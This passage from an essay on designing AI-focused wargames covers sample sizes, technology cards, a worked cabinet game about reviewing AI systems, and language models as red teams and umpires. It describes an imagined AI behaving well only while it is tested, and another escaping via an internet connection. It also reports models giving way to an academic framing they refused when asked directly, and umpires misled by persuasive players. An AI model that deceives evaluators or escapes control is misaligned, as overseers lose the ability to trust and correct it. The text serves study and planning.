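The numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% targets. The second bracket reflects how much groups vary by chance, and the last is the difference the designer hopes to detect. The result is about 20 groups per version, or 40 runs. With 12 people in each run, the experiment needs 480 people. More cautious formulas give a few more groups.

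Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of groups needed, so detecting a rise from 20% to 40% would take about 160 runs and 1,900 people. The calculation counts groups rather than players because the members of a group decide together.

| Game | Runs or teams | Did the AI differ between them by design? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs | No |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs | No |
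| *AI 2027* exercise | More than 30 runs | Its values did, by dice |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 runs | No |
| CSIS | 2 exercises, 29 people | Only what players knew about it |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 48 teams | Yes, the accuracy of a weapon |

Several projects have already done about as much work as forty runs would require, though that is a lot of runs for an AI game. Forty runs of two hours each, with 12 players per run, would take 960 player hours. RAND's games had taken 1,400 by October 2025, although those hours covered nine scenarios instead of one question. Smaller groups would also reduce the number of players needed, as Lamparth and colleagues needed only 214 people for their 48 teams.

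The *AI 2027* exercise may already contain part of an experiment, because it assigns the AI's values at random, by rolling dice. If the organisers have kept the rolls and results, they could compare how runs with different values ended, although any changes to the rules or odds between runs would complicate this.

The meaning of a control briefing based on "today's AI" can also change during a long series of games, a problem that nuclear games mostly avoid. The 43 runs of Intelligence Rising took almost four years, long enough for this to happen. An organiser should therefore run both versions side by side on each occasion and finish the series quickly.

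Using language models as players would be much cheaper. Lamparth and colleagues simulated 80 games for each set-up with OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The two more advanced models matched the human teams on only about half of the 21 possible actions, and whether the simulated players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to check them against human groups, which would bring back much of the cost.

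### Fixed menus and free invention

Even with enough groups, an experiment limits what players can do. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers have to trade off useful data, realism and engaging play. The more options players have, the more runs the designer usually needs. In the International Crisis Wargame, teams faced no live opponent, and nothing they did in the first scenario affected the second. This made the teams easy to compare, but it removed much of what makes a crisis difficult. Goldblum and Reddie admit that SIGNAL's requirements "limited some creativity".

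This objection is serious for exploratory games, which exist partly to find options nobody had listed. If the organisers of the animal version of the *AI 2027* exercise had given players a menu of 24 actions, they would have learned which of their own ideas the players preferred, and the vegan employees' strike might never have happened.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that experimental games don't have to be rigid, since chess allows deep creativity within strict rules. But chess players can't invent new pieces, and exploratory games require players to do something close to that. Designers of experimental games can keep some of that freedom by letting teams explain their plans in writing, which is how Schneider and colleagues learned that some teams wanted to automate nuclear launches.

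It makes more sense to use open games and experimental games at different stages. Bartels describes a RAND project that built a mathematical model of conflict in space and then ran a short game to check it. Players took some actions only to signal their intentions, which the model had left out, so the researchers added signalling to it. An open game can improve an experiment in the same way, by showing the designer which choices to offer players.

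Some wargamers doubt that games can test ideas at all. *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (Murphy, 2017) reports that Robert Rubel, a former professor at the Naval War College, considers treating separate games as data points "intellectually unsupportable" because the games differ too much and players do things they would not do in a real war. Murphy answers that social scientists learn from case studies that also differ, and that a test only has to provide evidence, not proof. Repeating the same game largely deals with the differences between games, but it doesn't make players behave more realistically.

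The employees' strike would suit a controlled test. The organiser could tell half the groups of animal advocates that an AI company still needs its staff, and the other half that it does not, then count how many groups in each half built their plans around sympathetic employees. With money for only six runs, an organiser would do better to leave the game open and see what players invent. Forty runs are worth paying for once an open game has produced a question like this one, whose answer could change how the advocates spend their money.

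## How to choose and write the assumption

Someone first has to decide what the imagined AI can do, and designers disagree about how far to go. *Wargaming for Innovation* (Rubel, 2014) favours conservative estimates of which new technologies will work and how soon they will be available. Rubel, who ran wargaming at the Naval War College, thinks games about the distant future are more likely to mislead. In 2003 he directed a game about future forces and tried to keep the imaginary equipment within reason, but one of the armed services threatened to pull out unless he included certain "advanced" concepts.

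Jim Dator, who founded the futures studies programme at the University of Hawaii, asks people to experience at least one future very different from the present, so that they stop expecting tomorrow to be a larger version of today (Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, 2023, *Utopia or Oblivion?*). He does not rank these futures by likelihood.

Rubel and Dator guard against different mistakes. Rubel saw military services give their own side weapons with no real research behind them, which makes a plan look better than it is. An imagined AI that makes the sponsor's plan fail flatters the sponsor much less, so a designer can make bolder assumptions about its abilities. But some sponsors want an alarming result, and a designer can nearly always produce one by making the AI strong enough. A better way to limit the AI is to work out what the plan depends on and give the AI just enough ability to make the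 plan fail.

### What the plan depends on

RAND researchers developed a method for finding a plan's weak points while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extending current trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead from what the planners already take for granted. Their method has five steps:

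1. List the plan's important assumptions, meaning those that would force significant changes to the plan if they were false.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could make false within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less safe.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually help to keep an assumption true.
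5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar's later book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), illustrates the terms with a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, booking the table is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance about borrowing a car is a hedging action.

Calling these assumptions the plan's dependencies helps distinguish them from a capability assumption, which is part of the game. The designer chooses a capability assumption that makes one of the plan's dependencies false.

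Planners write down some dependencies and overlook others. In a draft of the Army's future fighting concept, Dewar and colleagues found 23, of which the Army had stated 15. Among the examples they list, only unstated ones, such as the belief that America's long-range weapons would work, seemed important by their definition. They found dependencies by reading the plan for choices that make sense only in a certain kind of world, and by questioning the people who wrote it. Dewar also suggests showing the list to outsiders with a note that these are all the dependencies the planners could think of, since an outsider may add one that seemed too obvious to mention.

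To find out which dependencies might fail, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 Army and RAND experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before working out what the Army should now be doing. The questions showed which changes the experts thought could matter, without requiring them to predict any. A designer could ask AI researchers to imagine they had slept for three years, and let them ask ten questions about AI before advising a cabinet. If most of them asked whether AI companies still needed human researchers, the designer would have a good candidate for the game's assumption.

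To choose hedging actions, planners suppose that something their plan depends on has already failed. This "ascribes certainty to a failure that is only plausible", and players in an exploratory game do much the same. Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a world around the failure, with enough detail to make it vivid. The right details depend on who will use them. An engineer who has to make a weapon effective again needs to know what defeats it, while an officer rewriting tactics mainly needs to know the consequences. Similarly, a cabinet needs to know how quickly an AI does research but can manage without an explanation of how it does it.

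Each of these worlds normally contains one failure. Ten vulnerable dependencies could fail in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, so Dewar and colleagues explore the ten separately and add a combination only for a clear reason. This is a good practical argument for changing one thing at a time, as RAND's Day After exercises do. Citing business experience, Dewar and colleagues suggest three to six worlds.

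There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar recalls telling a manufacturing company in late 2000 that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. This is one anecdote from one of the method's inventors, but a game designer needs the method only to connect the imagined AI to a decision that somebody really has to make.

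### Technology cards

Players also need the assumption in a form they can use. In NATO's Disruptive Technology Assessment Game, each imagined system has its own card. Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues (2012) describe a Canadian version in *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part 1 Report and Analysis*. Over two days, 24 scientists and military officers worked on problems set in the Horn of Africa in 2020. Two teams of scientists, each with a military adviser, invented systems and described each on a card, usually a single page. A red team of officers then tried to defeat these systems.

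In one problem, the scientists had to rescue a kidnapped official from an armed convoy and proposed sedating everyone in it. The officers replied that sedating people in moving vehicles could endanger the hostage. In another, the scientists proposed piping clean water, with nutrients and medicines dissolved in it, to a refugee camp. The officers pointed out that people in some places go to great lengths to avoid water that tastes unfamiliar, a weakness that a specification of the pipes would not have revealed.

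The participants produced 47 cards. On the feedback forms, nine people agreed that the game had enabled them to develop systems using the chosen technologies, seven disagreed and six were unsure. One comment said the ideas might be too futuristic and another asked for more futuristic ones, which is the same disagreement Rubel and Dator had. Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues also found that the red team often pursued its own mission and ignored the cards. They recommended that the red team attack each card directly and that both sides then repair it together. The cards in an AI game would benefit from the same treatment before any minister sees them.

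The Canadians planned a second part in which officers would plan a mission, receive the cards and see whether their plans changed. This needs fewer groups than a design with separate control groups, because each group provides its own comparison. But it is weaker, since the officers might improve their plans simply by thinking about them for longer.

*Concept Development Assessment Games*, a set of slides about a sister method, describes cards for new concepts, which military and technical experts use in planning before they confront each other at a "challenge board". *Technology foresight*, from the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, describes how its Deftech programme imagines the effects of new technologies through use cases, meaning particular ways someone might use them. This is a good habit for card writers, because a minister learns almost nothing from "better reasoning"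 but can plan around "does 12 weeks of research in one week".

A card for an AI game should have at least five entries:

- **What the system does.** A task and a rate are easier to use than a label such as AGI.
- **Its limits.** Without them, players may treat the AI as able to do anything.
- **Its cost.** An AI that needs most of a company's computers forces the company to give something up.
- **Who has it.** A government may respond very differently if a rival has it too.
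- **What counters it.** The designer can keep this entry on the facilitator's copy if finding a countermeasure is the purpose of the game.

Rubel offers another way to keep costs in view. Each side receives a menu of capabilities under development and a budget too small to buy them all. One side invests, the other sees its choices and responds, and they continue until they reach the year in which the game is set. He does not consider the result an accurate prediction, but the process makes each side choose. He also warns that long-term developments in information technology are almost impossible to game, which is a good reason to write an AI card around one task.

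### Stories and contrasting futures

A card is easy to consult but doesn't give players much sense of the world around the AI. For a US Air Force wargame set in 2035, P. W. Singer and August Cole wrote fictional read-aheads, which players read before the game. *Setting the Stage* tells the story through conversations between an officer, Josh Haup, and a military language model. Haup drafts a speech for the head of the Air Force in 2030 and prepares a briefing in 2035, 72 hours before a war with China. Another conversation, set on the day war begins, serves as an inject. Each document opens with a plain summary of the situation.

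The format lets players quickly learn about drones, sabotage and codebreaking, and see what working with such an AI might be like. For example, when Haup asks for a speech ending on the Air Force's continued superiority, the AI objects that this contradicts the evidence and recommends a different ending.

But the stories also tell players what to conclude. The summary of the 2030 conversation states that the Air Force's old methods can no longer guarantee victory over China. By 2035 the AI considers it highly likely that China could destroy 94% of American military assets and bases in the region within 24 hours. Supplying these conclusions is reasonable if the Air Force wants players to start designing new methods, but not if it wants to know whether the old ones would fail, because the read-ahead already answers that question. A story for the cabinet game should describe how fast the AI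 works and let the players figure out how that affects their plan.

NATO's *Visions of Warfare 2036* (2023), an anthology of stories, makes a broader case for fiction. Its foreword points out that writers described advanced submarines, flights to the moon and the internet decades before they existed. These examples would be better evidence if someone had also counted the fictional inventions that never became real.

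A good story may help hold players' attention. *Developing Impactful Wargame Narratives through Storytelling* (Gordon, Yates and Gordon, 2021) recommends a premise of three sentences or fewer that is easy to explain, intriguing and driven by an event. It quotes a textbook's warning that a wargame almost always fails if players don't find its scenario compelling. Much of the paper's support comes from Pixar, whose record shows that its methods work for films but not whether they work for wargames. The three-sentence limit is still useful because players need to remember the assumption to keep to it.

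Contrasting futures suit an organisation that has no plan to test yet, or whose members all expect the same future. Dator uses four such futures. In continued growth, present trends go on. In collapse, society falls back to a lower stage of development. In a disciplined society, people restore places or values that they think progress has damaged. In transformation, technology changes life radically.

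For a cabinet that reviews AI systems, growth might mean that a few more systems arrive each year. Collapse might mean that war cuts off the supply of chips, and discipline might mean that voters decide to keep AI out of research. Under transformation, AI does nearly all the research. Only transformation needs a large capability assumption, so using all four scenarios would also show whether the cabinet has planned for AI that stops improving.

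Gartenstein-Ross and Urban's 2021 game, *Utopia or Oblivion?*, combined Dator's approach with forecasting. The first three turns were set in 2026, in a world based on forecasts of current trends. The last two were set in 2036, in a world designed using Dator's approach, and players faced the consequences of what they had done ten years earlier. By the end, Google had joined Puerto Rico to form a new state and applied to join an intelligence alliance. Such a game can make players less attached to their expectations, but this one introduced climate engineering, quantum computing and new kinds of state at the same time, so an organiser would struggle to tell which of them had changed a player's mind.

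### A worked example: the 13-week review

In an invented example, a cabinet bars companies from using a new AI system in research until officials have reviewed it for 13 weeks. The cabinet wants to know whether this rule would survive a large increase in the speed of AI research.

The designer first lists the conditions the rule depends on. New systems have to arrive slowly enough for officials to review them. The company has to report each system, and its staff have to be able to explain it. The system also has to behave the same way during the review as it will afterwards. A more capable AI could break several of these conditions, but the designer starts with how fast new systems arrive because that is the easiest to put into numbers.

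Suppose each new system takes 52 weeks of research to develop, where a "week of research" means what the company achieves in an average week at the time of play. The government has only one review team, which handles one system at a time. While the team reviews a new system, the company continues its research with an older, approved one. The designer then raises the AI's speed in steps.

| Research the AI does per week | Research gained during one review | New systems ready when the review ends | Can the reviewers keep up? |
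|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 13 weeks | None | Yes, with 39 weeks to spare before the next system |
| 4 weeks | 1 year | 1 | Only just |
| 12 weeks | 3 years | 3 | No |
| 52 weeks | 13 years | 13 | No |

The limit is 52 ÷ 13 = 4 weeks of research per week. Above that, systems arrive faster than officials can review them, so the rule first fails at the 12-week step. At that step, the company would produce 12 systems a year and the officials could review four. If each system took twice as much research, the limit would rise to eight weeks of research per week and the rule would still fail at 12.

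This much is clear without a game. The game is for finding out what ministers would do about it, and 12 a year is a good speed for that. At four a year, they might get by with overtime. At 52, a single team would have to finish each review in a week, and players might give up. At 12, they could hire three teams, cut the review to just over four weeks or slow the company down, and each choice has a drawback.

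The premise takes three sentences. The company's AI now does 12 weeks of research every week. The law requires a 13-week review of each new system. This morning, the company submitted one. Players also receive a card:

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| What it does | Twelve weeks of the company's research in one week, to today's standard, including time spent waiting for experiments |
| Limits | It cannot make chips or electricity. Newer systems make fewer mistakes but do research no faster. |
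| Cost | It uses 80% of the company's computers, leaving too few to serve all its customers |
| Who has it | This company and the government's review office. A rival abroad is about a month behind. |
| What counters it | Removing half the computers it uses halves its speed |

**Roles.** Eight people play the prime minister, the ministers for science, security and finance, the government's chief lawyer, the head of the review office, and the company's chief executive and head of research. The game includes the company because players in RAND's Robot Insurgency kept wanting to call firms that nobody played. A facilitator runs the game and someone else takes notes.

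**Frozen baseline.** Laws, budgets, alliances and the company's stock of computers stay as they are on the day of play, apart from the invented review rule. The rival and the review office's copy of the AI are deliberate exceptions, because it would be strange if nobody else had noticed such a fast system. Officials can use their copy to design tests and write reports, but not to shorten the review, because the law requires them to watch each new system at work for the full 13 weeks.

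**Turn one** lasts 40 minutes. The company has submitted System B and is still using System A. The cabinet must decide whether to keep the review as it is, and write its instructions on one page. After 20 minutes, the chief executive learns from an inject that System C will be ready in about four weeks, and decides whether to tell the ministers.

**Turn two** lasts 40 minutes and begins after thirteen weeks have passed, with Systems C, D and E ready. If the cabinet kept the rule, officials found a serious fault in System B in the ninth week. The company replies that System E does not have the fault and asks to start using it at once. If the cabinet cut the review to four weeks, the company has been using System B since the fourth week, and its own engineers found the fault in the ninth. The facilitator adapts these events if the cabinet chose something else. Halfway through the turn, players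 learn from another inject that the rival abroad has started using a system as good as System D, without any review.

**Debrief, 25 minutes.** The facilitator asks:

- What did you need that the government does not have?
- Which of those things would be worth having even if AI research never became faster than it is today?
- Would you have made the same decision if the AI did four weeks of research per week?
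- What could you watch for in real life that would tell you the speed was approaching four?
- Which entry on the card did you find hardest to believe, and did it affect your decision?

The cabinet can draw on the answers for its hedging actions and signposts. A player who does the arithmetic may also notice that saving the existing rule would mean removing two-thirds of the computers the AI uses. The chief lawyer then has to work out whether the government could do that under current law. The whole game lasts two hours, including 15 minutes for the briefing and objections.

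### Asking for the leap of faith

Practitioners offer plenty of advice on getting players to accept an assumption, but few have tested it. The facilitator can begin by stating the assumption openly: "For the next two hours, this AI does 12 weeks of research a week. We aren't claiming that it will, but we want to know what you would do if it did."

RAND's Two Moonshots gives some support for stating the AI's ability as a fact, because its players had to judge the company's claim for themselves. But nobody ran the same game with the claim confirmed for comparison. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban recommend mixing false reports with true ones to recreate the confusion of a real crisis. That may work well for events in the story, but the facilitator should keep the assumption about the AI's ability out of that mix.

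Telling players something once may not be enough. Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame planned to use a cyber weapon that their briefing had ruled out. A facilitator could leave the card on the table and ask a player to explain the assumption in their own words. These precautions take little effort, but the wargame did not test whether they work.

Players also need time to object, perhaps ten minutes before the first turn. Joseph Coates, a futurist whom Gartenstein-Ross and Urban quote, would ask a client who rejected a statement about the future to explain why. He thought people could not reject one without revealing some of their own assumptions. This is a consultant's experience, but asking why could also help in the cabinet game. If a finance minister insists that no company could afford so many computers, the designer would want to know whether the player is right about the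 card or doesn't know what AI companies now spend.

It is better for players to write down their objections before anyone speaks. Rubel has seen senior retired officers talk so much that they inhibited everyone else, and a prime minister could easily have the same effect. The notetaker records each objection with the player's role and asks again at the end. If finance ministers in several runs reject the same entry, either the card has a mistake or finance ministries have a blind spot. If players who object make different decisions from those who don't, anyone using the results should know that.

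Playing a role may itself reduce disbelief. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban draw on the wargaming specialists Peter Perla and E. D. McGrady, who argue that people take a story more seriously when they have to act on it. A player has to decide how to respond to the AI before the turn ends, whereas someone reading a novel can dismiss its AI as fantasy. The explanation is plausible, but it is a general theory of how people respond to fiction and games, and it would apply equally to a foolish assumption. Designers therefore have more reason to record what players believed beforehand if the game is very absorbing.

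During play, the notetaker can sort objections into two columns, "this could not happen" and "we could not respond". People often say the first when they mean the second. If the security minister calls the scenario impossible, the facilitator can ask what the minister would do this afternoon if it had happened anyway. If the minister has a ready answer, the objection was about likelihood, but if not, the minister has found a gap in the plan.

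Rubel gives an example of what can happen when nobody asks. In Japanese staff games before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a junior officer playing the American fleet placed a task force north-east of the island. Admiral Yamamoto's staff ignored the move because they did not believe the American commander would be so far-sighted or aggressive. People remember this case because the staff were wrong, and have presumably forgotten many unlikely moves that never happened. But the staff could have spent an hour working out how their own fleet would respond, even if they still thought the move unlikely.

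## Who decides what the imagined AI can do during play

Players will try something the technology card doesn't cover, however carefully the designer writes it. Suppose the security minister in the cabinet game distrusts System E, which the company wants to start using at once. The minister proposes a test in which officials build a copy of the electricity grid's control network, have System E run it for a week without revealing that it is a copy, and watch whether System E breaks any rules.

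The test works only if System E can't tell the copy from the real grid. The card doesn't cover this, and nobody can look up the answer because System E doesn't exist, so someone has to rule on it. If System E can't tell the difference, the cabinet has a quick way to check new systems. If it can, it can behave perfectly for a week and falsely reassure the officials.

One ruling can therefore settle the result of the whole game. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, takes up a warning from the wargaming analyst Stephen Downes-Martin, who thinks it a mistake to see umpires as impartial. Downes-Martin would have analysts study the umpires' behaviour as closely as the players'. A designer has at least five ways to rule on the minister's test:

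| Who or what decides | What happens to the test | What players can discover | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed script | The result is unclear, because the next inject was written that way | What they want to know and which tools they lack | The designer's expectations |
| A facilitator | The facilitator thinks such a capable AI would notice, so System E behaves perfectly | The consequences of a plan that nobody foresaw | The facilitator's beliefs about AI |
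| Dice and a table | The copy has a 45% chance of fooling System E, and a roll decides | How they cope with success or with failure | Whoever set the odds |
| A person playing System E | The player wonders why no engineer ever phones, guesses that the grid is fake and behaves well | Particular flaws in their plan | Human imagination and the wish to win |
| A language model playing System E | The model replies to a written description of the grid, and may reply differently next time | Many possible responses, at little cost | The model's training and the wording of its instructions |

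### Scripts, judgement and dice

A script keeps runs comparable, as in RAND's Day After exercises, and a critic can read it before anyone plays. But players never get to try the minister's idea. If several groups propose the same test, the designer can at least write an answer for later groups.

A facilitator can rule on any proposal in a minute. But a facilitator who thinks advanced AI will be cunning will run a different game from one who thinks it will be obedient, and the players may not know which game they are in. Intelligence Rising has this problem when its facilitators judge whether an AI is safe.

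Facilitators can keep their rulings consistent by writing down the reason for each one. Epstein cites work on wargame failures that recommends recording the main assumptions behind each assessment, because umpires who lose track of them start to break the game's own rules. If the facilitator writes, "System E notices because nothing on the copy ever goes wrong," the minister can ask officials to add broken equipment and angry customers. The facilitator then has to let the improved test work or find a new reason why it doesn't.

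The players can also set the odds themselves. In a method Epstein takes from the wargamer Mouat, everyone estimates the chance of success independently, then all reveal their numbers at once. In a small group, the umpire uses the median, so that one extreme answer has little effect. Suppose the eight players in the cabinet game give the copy a 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 80 and 90% chance of fooling System E. The median is halfway between 40 and 50, or 45%, so the test succeeds on a roll of 12 or higher on a 20-sided die.

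The die makes this look more scientific than it is, since the 45% still comes from eight guesses. The guesses are worth keeping, though, because they can show the cabinet where it disagrees with the person who knows most about AI. If the company's head of research said 10% and the ministers all said 70% or more, the cabinet has learned that it trusts a kind of test that the head of research doesn't trust.

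Dice also make some groups face an outcome that the facilitator would never have chosen. Over ten runs, the test would probably succeed in some and fail in others, so the organisers could see what ministers do in each case. If they can afford only two runs, they would do better to skip the dice and assign success to one run and failure to the other.

### When the red team wins too early

A person playing System E has a reason to look for weaknesses, unlike a script or a die. The *AI 2027* exercise gives the AI's role to a player for the whole game, but that player still thinks like a person. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about a Taiwan Strait conflict in which Americans played China, and suggests that they may have been mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks as they do. An organiser can reduce this problem by recruiting someone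 who knows the Chinese government well, but cannot do the same for System E because nobody has experience of being it.

Organisers are often tempted to limit a red team that does too well. The standard warning is Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise that combined a computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that blue could not intercept them. When the blue fleet approached, red struck first with missiles and small boats and sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships.

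The organisers refloated the fleet and started again. This time, red had to leave some of its air defences exposed and could not fire on certain aircraft bringing in blue troops. Van Riper stepped down as red commander partway through and complained that the organisers had scripted the result.

They denied rigging it. Thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live manoeuvres, and the exercise was supposed to spend about three weeks testing new ways of fighting. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it made more sense to revive the blue force and use the remaining days than to leave everyone idle.

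This argument is a good defence of the restart but a much weaker defence of the new limits on red. If the organisers had restarted with a new fleet and an unrestricted red team, they could have found out whether blue had learned anything. Because they held red back, they could still practise a landing but could no longer claim that it would have worked against an enemy free to resist it.

Drawing on the exercise, Bartels accepts in her War on the Rocks article that designers sometimes have to change a game during play, but says they should explain the change to the players and tell readers how it affects the findings. When organisers change the rules without a clear justification, players lose faith in the organisers and the results become invalid.

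The same problem could arise in the cabinet game if the person playing System E persuades an official to connect the copy to the internet, and System E escapes ten minutes into the turn. The facilitator should record the escape as a finding, ask the cabinet what would have prevented it, and then restart with the connection cut, telling the players why. Quietly ruling that the official refused would keep the game on schedule but hide the morning's most useful result.

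An imagined AI needs limits. Van Riper's boats and missiles resembled real ones, and the simulation had some basis for calculating what they could hit. But a player who speaks for a very intelligent AI can claim that it talked its way past anyone. The organiser can require the player to name the means, the cost and someone who might notice. Bartels would also base both sides' imaginary equipment on the same projections, so the review office could use its own copy of the AI to look for new deceptions.

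### ChatGPT plays Russia

A language model can play the red team, so organisers don't have to find a suitable person. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. Wolfe (2026) reports the results in *Playing the Adversary*. The institute wanted to find out how well an ordinary commercial model could play an adversary, not to test the attachés.

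In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform has anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with an escort from the Northern Fleet. NATO has to decide whether the platform is a commercial venture or a military encroachment. The game had five turns, and in each the attachés had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, although individual countries could still act.

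The model worked from a long written prompt that required it to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of different institutions and the risk of escalation before announcing a single national decision. Putin's regime carried the most weight. A penalty for escalation combined the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the replies for obvious errors but did not rewrite them. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside experts on Russia assessed how plausibly the model had played Russia.

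The model was a demanding opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also sent deniable underwater craft to deter another attempt. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. The model had also made up a respectable-sounding legal basis for Russia's presence, and the players had to debate how to answer it.

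The experts found this Russia too reasonable. It never made a direct nuclear threat, never used a private channel between leaders and never reacted out of proportion to what NATO had done. It seemed to apply steady pressure whatever the other side did. Its bureaucracy also had none of the delays, corruption and bad information that hamper the real one. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, and no one could identify why.

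The model also made mistakes. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. The gamemaster checked the model's output only lightly and let both errors through. OpenAI had replaced this model with newer ones by the time of the game, and today's models are far stronger, so such errors may now be rarer.

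A better model would not fix every fault, because some came from the instructions. Wolfe acknowledges that the escalation penalty rewarded caution and that the prompt described Russia's institutions but not Putin's temperament. The prompt also left out Russian military intelligence. The model's reasons described what a move achieved but not why the model chose it over another, roughly as the prompt had specified.

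Wolfe concludes that the model forced the sort of difficult choices that a human red team would. That may be true, but no human red team played the same scenario for comparison. The game shows that a model can keep 15 experienced officers busy, but it isn't evidence of how Russia would behave. Wolfe accepts that the accuracy of such an opponent is inherently difficult to check.

### Where does the escalation come from?

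The cautious Russia of the George Mason game is surprising because language models have a reputation for starting nuclear wars in simulations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier experiments. In one, all five models were prone to sudden escalation, and in another, a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kenneth Payne of King's College London set models against one another in simulated nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

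In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons lab, say that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. They expected something similar when they ran their own game, in which AI players controlled Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long and bitter border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and could propose any move. They avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations.

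League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that AI escalation may come more from the goals a game sets than from any disposition in the models.

League and Dawson contrast this idea with one in Panda and Reddie (2026), *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, which blames models' training text. Panda and Reddie say that text contains a lot about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about calming a crisis. League and Dawson admit they can't settle the question. They ran each version only a few times, and Payne's players, unlike theirs, had set goals and chose their moves from a menu.

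Other results suggest that the game's design matters. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that in Payne's study, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended scenarios but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Payne's game also included accidents. In 86% of matches, at least one action went further than the player had intended, and the models took these accidents into account in later moves.

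An older experiment shows how much a single instruction can affect a game's outcome. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) simulated a dispute between two invented countries 20 times with each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one game when both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, in four when one leader was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. The increase is unsurprising because the hawks' instructions treated war as an acceptable consequence. But anyone who saw only the games between two hawks might conclude that language models tend to start wars.

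Training could still have an effect, because a goal and a disposition can work together. Telling Red to win might make one model negotiate harder and another launch missiles. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed model. Some runs would set Red's goal and others would leave it open. Within each group, players would choose from a menu in some runs and write their own moves in others. This would separate the effects of the two differences between their game and Payne's. Testing the training explanation would also require other models.

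*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses an even stricter design to study the language of the prompt. Nine rounds of a worsening crisis are fixed in advance and the model decides only the tenth, so any difference must come from the language, not from earlier choices. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all of them took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's behavior in a wargame may therefore be a poor guide to what it would advise a real minister.

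Repeated runs alone won't expose a bias they all share. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives the same wrong weight however often he weighs the steak. They also saw a model that played France invade Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seemed to be reciting history instead of responding to the situation.

### Language models as umpires

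Software can also take the facilitator's place. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a system in which language models can play every role, including the umpire. The umpire model combines all the players' plans into an account of what happens next. Adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make it add riots and accidents that no player had ordered. At its worst, it repeated itself or invented plans that players had never made. In the cabinet game, such an umpire might announce that the security minister had also told the newspapers about the test.

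Epstein measured how consistently AI umpires rule, using 378 player actions from nine games about the Hugging Face break-in. Each action came with the player's estimate of its odds, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls the same and changed only how the umpire set the target number. When the umpire could set the target freely, running it again on the same actions changed 14 to 16% of the results. When the umpire started from the rulebook's number and could only adjust that number, a second run changed 3 to 6%.

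Replacing Anthropic's model with Google's changed only about three percentage points more than running the same model twice, and nine games are too few to be sure of that gap. Deciding how much freedom to give the model probably deserves more of a designer's time than choosing the model. Epstein cautions that the more consistent umpire is not necessarily the more accurate one. If the rulebook contains a mistake, such as a rule that a copy of the grid nearly always fools an AI, an umpire who follows the rulebook closely will repeat it.

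Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's results, but the number of successful actions changed by only eight because most reversals cancelled out. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings. An organiser who reports that "the government usually lost control" should therefore say how many rulings produced that result and whether it holds under a second umpire's rulings.

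Players can also talk an AI umpire into a bad ruling. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as umpires of a horror role-playing game, with players who phrased their requests persuasively. The average failure rate was 8.4% to 10.4%, depending on the setting, and arguments that only sounded logical worked best. Newer models were not reliably harder to fool. A security minister who declares the copy "mathematically indistinguishable" from the real grid might therefore get a better ruling than one who honestly describes its defects. Human umpires can be fooled this way too, but the study did not compare them with AI umpires.

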